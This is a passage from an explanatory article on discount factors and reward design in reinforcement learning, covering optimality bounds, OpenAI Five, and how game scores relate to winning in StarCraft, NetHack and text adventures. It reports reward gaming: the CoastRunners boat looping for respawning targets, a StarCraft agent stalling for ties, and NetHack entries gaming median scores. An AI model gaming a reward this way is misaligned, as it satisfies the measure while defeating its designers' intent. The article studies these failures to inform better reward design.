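Sladký points out in *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards* that Blackwell proved the policy exists without constructing it. An engineer also needs to know how high to set the discount factor. Grand-Clément and Petrik derived a sufficient value using results on how close together two roots of a polynomial can lie. Their formula requires only that the rewards and probabilities be fractions, but for the three-state game with the reward fixed at 0.9, it gives an effective horizon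 of about 2 × 10²¹ steps, when 30 would be enough.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, improve on this greatly. Their result also covers two-player games in which one player moves at a time and both can see the whole position. Let n be the number of states, W the size of the largest reward after scaling all rewards to whole numbers, and M the common denominator of the transition probabilities. The critical horizon is then at most

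4 · W · M^(n−1) · B + 1

where B is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 things, rounding down. For the three-state game W is 10, M is 1 and B is 6, so the bound is 241 steps, or γ of about 0.996. For the line world it is 701 steps, against a true value of 12.

The bound still grows exponentially with the number of states, and some games need horizons of that order. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one based on coin tosses. In the starting state, the player can do nothing and earn 0, or toss a coin and earn 1. Tails returns the player to the start. Heads moves the player one place along a chain, where the tossing continues, and enough heads in a row lead to a trap where the player loses 1 per step forever. With 20 states, it takes 19 heads in a row to reach the trap. A player who keeps gambling is certain to reach it eventually, yet gambling remains the best discounted policy until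 the effective horizon reaches about 524,000 steps.

Games without chance are easier. For them, a horizon of 4 · W · (n+1)n(n−1)/6 + 1 steps guarantees the best average reward per step, which is enough to prevent endless losing circles. With 1,000 states and rewards no larger than 1, this is still 667 million steps. That bound covers the worst case. Most games of that size will need far fewer steps, but how many depends on the game.

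All these formulas require the number of states and the exact probabilities, which a learning agent in a large game does not have. They also assume that the algorithm solves the discounted problem exactly. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* warns that, at limited numerical precision, an algorithm can also miss the Blackwell-optimal policy if γ is too close to 1, because the differences between policies become too small to register. The usable range of γ therefore also has an upper limit, which depends on the software.

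### Loss that better learning cannot remove

If γ cannot go high enough, some loss may remain however well the agent learns. Yin and colleagues put a limit on this loss. They compare the best total return with the total return of a policy learned by reducing the discounted Bellman loss, which is the average squared gap between the agent's value estimates and their learning targets. The difference is at most the sum of three terms:

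2L·√(ξ(1−γ)V)·ℓ^(1/4) + 2L·√(ξℓ) + 2L·√ξ·(1−γ)·V

Here L is the length of the longest possible game, ℓ is the Bellman loss, V bounds the size of the agent's value estimates, and ξ measures how poorly the training data cover the situations a policy might meet. As learning improves, ℓ and the first two terms shrink towards zero. The last term remains because it does not contain ℓ.

A large upper bound does not prove that the loss is large. For games of up to 1,000 steps, with values no greater than 1, γ = 0.99 and ideal coverage (ξ = 1), the last term is 20, although no policy could lose more than about 1. When games can go on forever, L is infinite and the bound places no limit on the loss. The worked examples are stronger evidence that perfect learning can leave a loss, because in them the agent knows every value exactly and still circles.

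Yin and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to change the value the algorithm assigns to the end of the game, normally 0. In their three-state example, a terminal value of 2/γ raises the discounted return of leaving from −1 − γ to −1 + γ. This is higher than the −1 from circling, so the agent leaves.

They tested the idea with DQN and a second algorithm, A2C, in a random ten-state environment where each ordinary step gave a reward of -0.1 to -0.2 and reaching the end gave -20. Staying for 500 steps gives a total reward of -50 to -100, but at γ = 0.99 even staying forever gives a discounted total of only -10 to -20. With a terminal value of 0, the agents stayed until the 500-step limit. With the terminal value that the theory recommends, they left after roughly 100 steps. In a mirror-image environment with positive rewards, agents ended the game for a reward of 20 and missed a larger total,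 and a large negative terminal value kept them playing.

The recommended terminal values are very large. In the ten-state environment, the formula gives a bonus of at least 2,100, more than a hundred times the total penalty for reaching the end, and the bonus grows exponentially with the number of states. When rewards are negative, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will not adopt the worst policy. A wrong terminal value can also do harm. In CartPole, where an agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced, a terminal value of 0 already works. When the researchers set it just above 100, A2C learned to let the pole fall within ten steps.

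The other remedy, meant for larger problems, rewrites the rewards of games the agent has already played. The program ranks past games by total return and assigns them new discounted returns in the same order, with a minimum gap between good games. It then adds the same small amount to every reward in a game so that the game's discounted return matches its new value. At γ = 0.97 this improved results in all four simulated control tasks tested, and in two lunar-landing tasks the results came close to those at γ = 0.99. In two walking tasks with episodes of up to 8,000 steps, agents that used the method with γ = 0.99 ended with better results than ordinary agents at both 0.99 and 0.999. Each result averages only five runs, and the method is sensitive to the size of the minimum gap. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 cut one algorithm's average score on a landing task from 218 to 147.

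This method might work less well in games of chance. It raises or lowers every reward in a game according to how the game turned out, so a poor move in a lucky game would gain credit along with the good ones.

*Reward Tweaking* instead learns a replacement reward for each state and time. Dividing the reward at step t by γ^t would cancel the discount exactly, but at γ = 0.99 this would multiply a reward at step 1,000 by about 23,000. The method looks for less extreme replacements. It compares pairs of past episodes, or parts of them, and adjusts the new rewards until whichever of the pair has the higher original total also has the higher discounted return. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with episodes of 1,000 steps, it raised the average total from about 3,200 to 3,400 at γ = 0.99. With shorter horizons, the replacement reward was harder to learn and results varied more between runs.

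## Why agents are trained with a discount, and what happens when it is raised

Setting γ to 1 would remove the pressure to rush a win, and the robot on the line would walk to its goal. Most engineers still train game-playing agents with a discount, partly because it makes value learning more stable and easier to analyse, and partly because agents with a shorter horizon often do better even when judged on total reward.

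### Bounded values, shrinking errors and noise

A discount keeps returns finite in a task that never ends. If no reward is larger than R, no return can exceed R/(1−γ). This is a weak argument for discounting in games, because a game of at most H steps has an undiscounted return of at most H·R, or at most 1 if the only reward is 1 at the end.

Discounting also helps reduce errors in an algorithm's value estimates. Each learning target contains γ times the estimate for the next state, so an error of 1 in that estimate adds an error of only γ to the target. If the algorithm updates every state this way, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, which makes the update a *contraction*. The largest error therefore falls to a tenth of its size within about 230 sweeps at γ = 0.99 and 2,300 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 1 the errors are no longer guaranteed to shrink with each sweep, but in a game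 of at most H steps, H sweeps are enough to carry the final result back to the opening position.

A longer horizon also magnifies errors in the agent's model of the game. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) proves that if an inaccurate model makes each one-step target wrong by at most e, the resulting values are wrong by at most e/(1−γ). An error of 0.01 per step can therefore grow to 1 at γ = 0.99 and to 10 at γ = 0.999.

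The contraction argument applies to a table with a separate entry for each state. In a neural network, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. Nota and Thomas (2019) point out in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that value learning can then diverge even with a discount. In practice, a high γ seems to make this worse. *Reward Tweaking* trained agents on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, with values of γ between 0.9 and 1. Total reward was highest at about 0.99. Below that, the agents planned over too short a horizon, and above it, according to the paper, learning became unstable. By Blackwell's theorem, a perfect learner would lose nothing once γ was high enough.

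Another reason for discounting is that it reduces noise. Suppose the reward at each step varies independently with a variance of 1. The variance of the discounted return is then at most 1/(1−γ²), or about 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999. Without a discount, it would be 10,000 in a game of 10,000 steps. If an action affects only the next few rewards, the later ones add noise that makes its effect harder to see. But if the effect arrives late, the discount removes it along with the noise. Discounting hardly helps when the only reward comes at the final step T, because γ^T shrinks the difference between a good move and a bad one about as much as it shrinks the noise.

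### Less data, shorter horizon

Jiang and colleagues gave a less obvious reason to discount. They argued that an agent with little data can find a better policy by planning over a shorter horizon than the one used to judge that policy. In their setup, the agent estimates the rules of its environment from recorded play and uses a *planning* γ to calculate the best policy for those estimated rules. The researchers then judge the policy in the true environment with a higher *evaluation* γ.

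When data are scarce, the estimated rules contain errors due to chance. An agent that has seen a risky move succeed twice in two attempts will treat it as certain to succeed. The further ahead the agent plans, the more of these errors it can combine into a plan that works under the estimated rules but not under the real ones. This is *overfitting*, the same problem that affects a statistical model with too many parameters.

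Jiang and colleagues counted the policies that could be optimal for a given set of rewards under some choice of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, because the agent always takes the largest immediate reward. Raising γ can add policies to this set but never removes any. With S states and A actions, the set eventually contains at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies. With a low γ, an agent learning from a misleading sample therefore has fewer policies to choose among.

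They also proved a limit on how much value the agent can lose. Write H for the planning horizon and H* for the evaluation horizon, and let no reward be negative or larger than 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

(H* − H) + 2H²·√(ln(2·S·A·N/δ)/(2n))

where n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, and N is the number of policies that could be optimal at the planning γ. The part H* − H is the cost of ignoring later rewards. The rest is the cost of errors in the estimated rules, which grows with the square of the horizon and shrinks as data accumulate. The best compromise usually lies in between and moves towards H* as n grows.

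The formula is far too loose for choosing γ. With 10 states, 2 actions, an evaluation horizon of 100 steps and 95% confidence, n would have to be about 11,000 before the formula's minimum fell at a planning horizon of even 10 steps.

The experiments, which are more informative, used 1,000 random environments of that size and an evaluation γ of 0.99. Each environment supplied 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 short runs of ten random actions. The best planning γ averaged somewhere between 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps, and it rose with the amount of data. However, each action in these environments leads at random to one of five states out of ten, so the agent's earlier actions hardly matter after a few steps, whereas a wrong turn in the maze can matter 200 steps later.

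A further test used RockSample, a standard planning problem with episodes of hundreds of steps. The agent had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations before each move. Among search depths of up to 20 steps, an intermediate depth always gave the most reward per episode, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed exactly what a lower γ does to value learning. In its simplest form, the algorithm changes its estimate V(s) for a state s in proportion to

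r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state. Let γ* be the discount factor that the task calls for. Multiplying the expression by γ*/γ and rearranging gives

(γ*/γ)·r + γ*V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ* − γ)/γ)·V(s)

This is the ordinary update at γ*, with larger rewards and an added term that pulls V(s) towards zero. For example, training at 0.9 when γ* is 0.99 is the same as training at 0.99 with every reward multiplied by 1.1, a slightly lower learning rate, and a pull equal to a tenth of the current estimate. Statisticians call such a pull *regularisation*, and use it to prevent extreme estimates based on a few lucky samples. States that the agent rarely visits get little of this pull, and Amit and colleagues accordingly found that lowering γ helped less when the data covered the states unevenly.

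They then trained agents to control simulated bodies, with at most 200,000 steps of experience, and judged them on undiscounted total reward. They repeated each experiment 20 times and tested each final policy on 1,000 new episodes. With 200,000 steps, the best γ was about 0.99. With less experience, lower values were generally better, although the tasks varied widely.

So a lower γ can improve undiscounted performance, but there are other ways to regularise. Amit and colleagues also tried keeping γ at 0.999 and penalising large weights in the value network. This helped less than lowering γ in some tasks and more in others, especially with little data. Where the penalty works, the engineer can keep a long horizon.

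### OpenAI Five: a longer horizon with plenty of data

If agents need a short horizon because they lack data, an agent with an enormous amount of data should benefit from a long one. The best-documented test of this is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2. In the game, two teams of five players try to destroy a building called the ancient in the enemy's base. Each player controls a "hero" and collects gold and experience. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the agent acts 7.5 times a second, so it makes about 20,000 decisions per game. According to OpenAI (2018), the system played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day.

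Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the goal as maximising the probability of beating professional players. In practice they trained on a *shaped* reward, one that also pays for progress along the way. Team members who knew the game chose the amounts at the start of the project and changed them little afterwards. Some of them were:

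| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 |
| Destroying a third-tier tower | 4.5 |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 |
| Each unit of experience gained | 0.002 |
| Death of the agent's own hero | −1 |

A barracks was nominally worth more than a win, but the program adjusted the rewards in three ways. First, it multiplied every reward except the one for the result by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because the late game otherwise produced far more reward than the early game. After 45 minutes, a barracks earned a reward of only 0.6. Second, it subtracted the other team's average reward, so that a gain for one side was a loss for the other. Third, a setting called team spirit controlled how much each hero shared in its teammates' rewards. This setting rose from 0.3 to 1 during training, and at 1 all five heroes received the same reward.

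The engineers raised γ as the agent improved. In a run before June 2018, they took it from 0.998 to 0.9997, which increased a reward's half-life, the time in which it loses half its weight, from 46 seconds to five minutes. OpenAI noted that the longest half-life in the paper introducing PPO, the learning algorithm it used, was half a second. In the main run, from June 2018 to April 2019, the engineers lengthened the effective horizon from 60 seconds to 840. The table shows how much a win at the end of a 45-minute game weighs at the start, for each horizon the project reported.

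| Agent | Effective horizon | γ | Weight of a win 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, start of main run | 60 seconds | 0.9978 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Starting agent in the horizon experiment | 180 seconds | 0.9993 | 0.0000003 |
| Rerun, a second agent, at the end | 360 seconds | 0.9996 | 0.0006 |
| OpenAI Five, end of main run | 840 seconds | 0.9998 | 0.04 |
| Agent rewarded only for the result | 1 hour | 0.99996 | 0.47 |

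At the shorter horizons, the opening moves were aimed at gold, experience and towers, because the final victory was too distant to influence them meaningfully.

Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training at several different horizons. The longer the horizon, the more games the continued agent won against the original. The gains became smaller but persisted up to the longest horizons tried, 6 to 12 minutes. This is good evidence for a high γ, at least for an agent that can already play well, because the experiment measured wins rather than reward and included an agent that continued at 180 seconds for comparison.

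The last increase, from 360 to 840 seconds, may not have been necessary. Rerun, which the team trained from scratch in the final version of the game, never went beyond 360 seconds. It took about a fifth of the computation to train and still won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Rerun also had settled code and settings from the start, so the comparison does not show that 840 seconds was too long. Berner and colleagues did conclude that the increase had not been important.

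The team also tried rewarding only the result. In an earlier one-against-one version of the game, an agent trained this way learned about ten times more slowly and reached a skill rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best agent with shaped rewards. In the full game, a small-scale run with a one-hour horizon reached a rating of 155, well above the 100 or so of a hand-written program, but it needed far more games than the agent with shaped rewards. It played the opening less well and had learned to coordinate fights near the end. The horizon and the reward both changed in this run, so their effects can't be separated, but it does show that learning from the result alone was possible over thousands of steps.

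While investigating another fault, a team member accidentally found a gap between the shaped reward and winning. They had replaced 128 of the network's learned numbers with zeros, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original but earned about the same shaped reward. The team believed this was why training had missed the improvement.

The agent's early style also resembled the kind of play a discount encourages. It won in under 20 minutes when it got ahead, and often took over 45 minutes to lose when it fell behind. Berner and colleagues attribute this to its preference for large fights early on, which left it unable to recover if they went badly. By the end of training, it had learned to avoid fights and gather resources when behind.

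In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions, by two games to none, in matches limited to 17 of the 117 heroes. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that the human players abandoned.

### The missing power of γ

PPO belongs to a family of algorithms called *policy-gradient methods*, which adjust the policy directly and make an action more likely when a higher return follows it. To increase the discounted return as seen from the start of the game, the average adjustment should be

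E[ψ₀Q₀ + γψ₁Q₁ + γ²ψ₂Q₂ + …]

Here Q_t is the expected discounted return from step t onward after the chosen action, and ψ_t is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make that action more likely. Common implementations leave out the powers of γ in front and use

E[ψ₀Q₀ + ψ₁Q₁ + ψ₂Q₂ + …]

This is because, with the full formula and γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 would have a weight of 0.7%, and the agent would learn almost nothing about the late game. The shorter formula gives every decision the same weight, but each Q is still discounted, so the agent remains short-sighted at every step.

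Nota and Thomas proved that the shorter formula does not, in general, maximise any objective. Their example is a game with two decisions. The agent continues past the first step with probability p, and if it reaches the second, it collects a reward of 1 with probability q. The discounted return is γpq, so its slope is γq as p changes and γp as q changes. The shorter formula gives γq and p instead.

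Suppose these were the slopes of some objective. Raising p from 0 to 1 while q is 0 adds nothing to it. Raising q from 0 to 1 while p is 1 adds 1. Lowering p back to 0 while q is 1 subtracts γ, and lowering q back to 0 changes nothing. The policy is now back where it started, but the objective has grown by 1 − γ, which is impossible.

The update can also lead to the worst possible policy. In another of the paper's examples, the agent makes two decisions in a row and must choose the good action with the same probability in both. At the first decision, the good action earns 2 more than the bad one. At the second, it earns 4 less immediately but 200 more one step later. With γ = 0, the correct gradient depends only on the first decision, so the agent learns to choose the good action and earns a total of 99. The shorter formula adds the two immediate differences, 2 and −4, so the agent learns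 to choose the bad action and earns −99, the lowest total available. No engineer would train with γ = 0 on this task, and a network that could treat the two states separately would at least get the first decision right.

Nota and Thomas reviewed eight well-known algorithms in the stable-baselines library, including PPO. All the implementations leave the powers of γ out of the gradient formula, and only one of the eight original papers acknowledged the omission. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) also notes that researchers have often mistaken this shorter formula for the gradient of the discounted objective. It is therefore only approximately true that such an agent "maximises discounted reward", however well it learns.

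Language models are usually trained with γ = 1, which makes the two formulas identical. Each token, a word or part of a word, is one step, so at γ = 0.999 a final reward of 1 for a correct answer would be worth 0.37 after 1,000 tokens and 0.00005 after 10,000. This would give the model a strong incentive to keep answers short, even when that made them less accurate. Discounting isn't needed to keep the total reward bounded, because the model receives a single reward between 0 and 1. Noise is still a problem, because that one reward has to serve as feedback on thousands of choices.

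### Tasks that never end, and average reward

Some tasks, such as controlling a city's traffic lights, have no final step. Naik and colleagues argued in 2019 that the discounted objective is unsound for these tasks once the agent has to rely on an approximation, such as a neural network. One policy can be the best from every state if the agent uses a table. But when it uses an approximation, a change that improves its behaviour in one state may worsen it in another, so somebody has to decide how much each state counts.

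The natural choice is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it. Let V̄ be the average discounted value under this weighting and r̄ the average reward per step. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, and in the long run the next state has the same distribution as the current one. Averaging both sides gives

V̄ = r̄ + γV̄, and so V̄ = r̄/(1−γ)

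If a policy's discounted values are averaged over the states it visits in the long run, the result is its average reward multiplied by a number that depends only on γ. The discount therefore cannot change which policy is best, and the engineer is in effect maximising average reward. If the values are instead weighted by how likely the agent is to start in each state, γ can affect which policy is best. That weighting is reasonable for a game, which begins from a known position, but arbitrary for traffic lights.

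*Average-reward learning* drops the discount. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the average reward per step, r̄, and its learning target is the reward minus r̄ plus the estimated value of the next state. A state's value is then how much more reward than average the agent can expect from there. Subtracting r̄ also helps when there is a discount. If the average reward is 1 and γ is 0.999, all values are around 1,000, while the differences between states that guide the agent's choices may be only a few points. The subtraction removes the large part that the values share. In a game that can end early, however, it also penalises each step, which gives the agent a new incentive to finish quickly.

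Using average reward instead of discounted reward also has drawbacks. Without γ, the value update no longer shrinks errors by a fixed factor, and a single average describes a policy only if the policy's long-run average reward is the same from every starting state.

Average reward does not solve the problem of winning either. If an agent plays one game after another with a reward of 1 for each win, its average reward per step is

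P(win) / average length of a game

In the maze, this comes to 0.003 for the cautious policy A, 0.012 for the fast policy B and 0.0005 for the coin collector C. B again comes first, with four times A's figure. B is the right choice for someone who wants as many wins per hour as possible, but A is still the most likely to win any one game.

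## Points and victories: when a high score goes with winning and when it does not

With γ = 1, an agent whose reward is the game's points maximises its expected score. In the maze, it would choose policy C, which averages 200 points and wins 30% of the time, over policy A, which averages 100 points and wins 90% of the time, because reaching the exit earns no points. In other games, points are much more closely linked to winning.

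### What agreement requires

Let p be the probability that a policy wins. Its expected score splits according to the result:

expected score = p × (average score when it wins) + (1 − p) × (average score when it loses)

If neither average varied between policies, and wins scored more than losses, the expected score would rise with p, so score and win probability would rank all policies in the same order. The two rankings can differ when a policy can raise either average without winning more often, as C does.

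An agent has little opportunity to score highly without winning if the scoring system awards points only for progress towards the win. Coins along the shortest safe route to the exit would do no harm, because an agent could collect them all only by taking that route. The supply of points also has to be limited. If a coin on that route reappears after the agent takes it, the agent can keep earning points from it for as long as the game lasts.

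In a game with an opponent, a player's gain should also be an equal loss for the opponent. A score that counts only the player's own gains is higher for a 100–120 loss than for a 50–40 win. OpenAI Five's engineers dealt with this by subtracting the other team's average reward.

Pong meets all these conditions. Each point brings one side closer to the 21 it needs to win, neither side can score more than 21, and a point for one player counts against the other. If the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, it is positive exactly when the agent wins. An agent that averages 20 must win at least 95% of its games, because a win adds at most 21 to the total and a loss subtracts at least 1. But an agent that averages 0 could win anywhere from 5% to 95% of its games, depending on how close they are. Even in Pong, a larger average margin can go with fewer wins, as in Go.

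Many games fall short of these conditions but pay a bonus for winning. Suppose that a win is worth B points and that everything else in the game is worth between 0 and R points. Let S be the policy with the highest expected score and W the policy with the highest win probability. Since S scores at least as much as W,

(other points under S) + B·P(win under S) ≥ (other points under W) + B·P(win under W)

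If a win earns a bonus of B points, and the expected points from everything else differ by at most R between policies, then the policy that maximises expected score has a probability of winning at most R/B below the highest achievable. For example, if the coins in the maze were worth at most 300 points in total and the exit 3,000, the difference would be at most ten percentage points.

For the three maze policies, a bonus of 167 points is enough to put A ahead of C. With a bonus of 200, each percentage point of win probability is worth 2 points, so the agent would still accept a drop of up to 5 percentage points in its chance of winning to pick up a 10-point coin.

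Winning usually ends the game, so an agent that can collect points forever does better to keep playing. R is then infinite, and no bonus for winning is large enough to make up for the points the agent would lose by stopping. A time limit makes R finite again. The agent can then collect points until the last safe moment and win just before time runs out, and the only drawback of waiting is the extra risk of failing to win.

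### A boat that never finishes

CoastRunners is a motorboat racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* described an agent that learned to play it for points. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players. According to OpenAI, its score was also higher than anyone could get by completing the course in the normal way.

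The agent could collect the points repeatedly without getting any closer to the finish. DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not "potential-based". Potential-based shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

The advantage is only 20%, so a moderate bonus for finishing might have made a normal race the better choice. But the boat keeps earning points for as long as it stays in the lagoon, so a longer race would need a larger bonus.

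People who were trying to finish the race probably scored higher when they raced well, since they passed the targets on the way. Such a correlation is poor evidence of how well an agent trained to maximise the score will race, because the agent may find ways of playing that none of those people would try.

### StarCraft II: a score that rewards hoarding

In StarCraft II, two players mine resources, construct buildings and raise armies, and a player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) introduced a version of the game for research and tested two rewards on it. The first was 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The second was the change in the score that the game shows players at the end.

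This score adds up the player's unspent resources, completed upgrades, and surviving units and buildings, including those under construction. Spending resources leaves it unchanged, because the player exchanges minerals for something of equal value.

| Event | Change in score | Effect on the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Mining 100 minerals | +100 | Helps if the player spends them well |
| Spending 100 minerals on soldiers | 0 | Usually helps |
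| Losing those soldiers in a battle | −100 | Usually hurts |
| Destroying an enemy building | 0 | Helps, and is necessary to win |

An agent raises its score most by mining as fast as possible and losing nothing, so it needs an army only for defence. Sacrificing 200 minerals' worth of soldiers to destroy the last enemy building would win the game, but it would lower the score by 200 and end the mining. Vinyals and colleagues note that the score "correlates to some extent with winning or losing", which is plausible because a player with a larger economy can build a larger army.

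Three neural network designs trained against the easiest of the game's built-in opponents. Each design had 100 training runs with different settings, each lasting 600 million decisions. A game counted as a tie after 30 minutes, or about 5,000 decisions. Most agents that trained on the score learned to keep the initial workers mining and built nothing.

The agents played poorly even by the standard of the score, since building more workers would have let them mine faster and score more. In a smaller test that rewarded only collecting resources, the best agent averaged 3,978, compared with 6,880 for a games tester at DeepMind and 7,566 for a top-ranked player. In that test, only the best agent of one design learned to build extra workers. The agents' passivity in the full game therefore came partly from weak learning, so the way the game calculates the score is better evidence than their behaviour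 of a conflict between score and winning.

The agents that trained on results did no better at winning, and no agent with either reward learned to win a game. The most successful of the agents trained on results stalled for ties by lifting its buildings out of reach, which the Terrans, one of the game's three races, can do. This improved its reward without increasing its chance of winning.

A year later, in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, Pang, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained agents that did win. They made the task easier by using a small map and only two types of soldier. They also gave the agents ready-made sequences of actions taken from expert games. One part of the agent managed the base, another fought, and a controller switched between them every eight seconds.

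Training on the game's score did not help these agents win more. Pang and colleagues report that score and win rate sometimes did not rise together, especially against weaker opponents, because an agent trying to raise its score could miss its best chance to attack. The training run they show for this was against level 2 of the ten levels of built-in opponent, so they give little evidence of a difference between levels. A difference would make sense, though, because an early attack can beat a weak opponent while the agent's economy and score are still small, whereas a strong opponent may survive until the agent has built up both.

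Rewarding only the result worked about as well as a hand-designed reward against weak opponents, but noticeably worse at level 7. The hand-designed reward combined counts of units and buildings with the final result and a time penalty. Another version, built from the game's detailed statistics, performed only slightly worse. It shared some quantities with the score, such as the total value of the player's units, but it also included the game's result and rewarded the fighting part of the agent according to the value of the enemy units and buildings it destroyed. It is unclear which of these two additions mattered more.

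The best agent won 93 of 100 games against the level 7 opponent, the strongest that does not cheat, and 43 of 100 against level 10. An agent with a different combat method won 66% at level 7 but only 39% at level 5. Many of its other games were ties, because it sometimes missed a hidden enemy building after winning the fighting. The researchers largely fixed this by letting the agent send its army to a series of positions they had chosen in advance.

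StarCraft agents soon became much stronger. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server. It first learned from human games, then trained against versions of itself with winning as its main reward.

### NetHack: scores from twelve thousand to seven million

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that people often take years to master. To win, or "ascend", the player must descend through about 50 randomly generated levels, retrieve an amulet and carry it back up. Death is permanent. The game awards points for many things along the way, including killing monsters, collecting gold and reaching deeper levels.

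*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) shows that scores in NetHack are only loosely tied to winning. A player needs at least 12,200 points to ascend, which is how the game is won, but the average in a sample of 20,000 winning human games was 6.98 million. Some experts try to win with as low a score as possible. A losing game can also outscore a winning one. The best program in the challenge scored more than 30,000 in one in 20 of its games as a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, without coming close to ascending.

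The organisers ranked the entries by number of wins, then by median score, then by mean score. An entry with a single win in the 4,096 test games would have ranked above any entry without one, whatever their median scores. No entry won a game, so the median decided the ranking. The top entry had a median score of 5,300.

A median rewards consistency, because raising one game's score from 10,000 to 100,000 does not change a median of 5,300, while raising one from 5,000 to 6,000 can. The challenge also assigned starting characters in rotation, so teams had good reason to concentrate on the weak ones. Some programs stayed in the top few levels of the dungeon, where the monsters are less dangerous. This protected weak characters but made winning impossible, and it probably contributed to the many deaths from starvation, because an agent that does not explore soon runs out of food. Other programs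 ended their games once they reached a certain score, to save evaluation time, which was limited.

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, a set of game tests for language models, replaced the NetHack score with a measure based on how often people win. They took a large collection of human games and recorded the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level in each. (A character gains experience levels mainly by killing monsters.) For every level, they then calculated the share of players reaching it who went on to win. If 1,000 players reached a certain dungeon level and 50 of them won, reaching that level would count as 5% progress. The first level counts as 0% and ascending as 100%. An agent's progress is the higher of its two values:

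progress = max(share of wins after reaching its deepest dungeon level, share of wins after reaching its highest experience level)

Unlike the score, this measure gives no credit for gold or for kills that no longer raise the character's level. It also has a clear unit, the chance that a person who got that far would win. But it does not estimate the agent's own chance of winning. People who reach dungeon level 10 usually have the equipment and knowledge to survive there. An agent trained to maximise progress might learn to run down every staircase, which would earn it the same credit, but it would die soon afterwards.

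Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, report both score and progress for 14 language models, which they tested with a library of 78 ready-made skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. The models rank in the same order on both measures, except that two pairs of adjacent models swap places. GPT-5 came first on both, with an average of 1,279 points and 4.6% progress.

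None of these models had trained on the NetHack score, so the agreement may only mean that better players do better at everything. The researchers also trained two smaller models with the change in score as the reward, which is a stricter test. The results for one of them, Qwen-3.5-4B, were:

| Actions available | Trained on score? | Score | Progress | Deepest dungeon level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
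| Single game commands | No | 36 | 0.29% | 1.17 |
| Single game commands | Yes | 335 | 1.94% | 1.54 |
| Ready-made skills | No | 216 | 1.49% | 2.45 |
| Ready-made skills | Yes | 675 | 4.36% | 5.51 |

Training on score raised progress with both sets of actions, so the score is a useful reward for a beginner. In the middle two rows, score and depth diverge slightly. The trained agent with single commands scored about 55% more than the untrained agent with skills, but on average it stayed almost a full dungeon level shallower. It also made more progress, presumably because it gained more experience levels near the surface and the progress measure takes the higher of the depth and experience values.

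All of these averages are far below the 12,200 points that a win requires, and games stopped after 5,000 steps, whereas winning games usually last tens or hundreds of thousands of turns. The experiment therefore shows that score is a reasonable guide in the opening stages, but it does not show whether an agent that kept maximising points would ever turn back with the amulet.

### Adventure games: points for curiosity

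*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 25 of Infocom's text adventures from the 1980s, in which the player types commands to solve puzzles and advance the story. Earlier researchers had often used the games' own points as their main measure. Phan and colleagues consider points a weak guide to how close a player is to finishing, because the designers often used them to encourage exploration or replaying. A player can finish *Moonmist* or *The Witness*, a detective game with as many as 30 endings, without the maximum score.

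The researchers instead marked the puzzles and events a player must get through to finish each game, and measured the percentage the model completed. These checkpoints meet two of the conditions for agreement, because they lie on the way to the end and a model cannot gain by repeating one. The third condition does not apply because the games have no opponent.

Progress and finished games still did not rank the models identically, even with the official hint booklets available:

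| Model | Average progress | Games finished out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68.0% | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 61.4% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60.5% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 42.1% | 1 |
| Grok 3 | 41.9% | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.5% | 0 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 29.8% | 1 |

The general trend is the same, and with so few finished games, a difference of one could easily be due to chance. But averages also don't show how progress is distributed across games. A model that gets 70% of the way through every game finishes none of them, while one that finishes ten games and makes no progress in the rest averages only 40%. Without the hints, GPT-5 averaged 37.8% progress and no model finished a game. Each run lasted at most 500 steps, though extending some runs to 800 steps added little progress.

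### Slay the Spire 2: close agreement, partly by design

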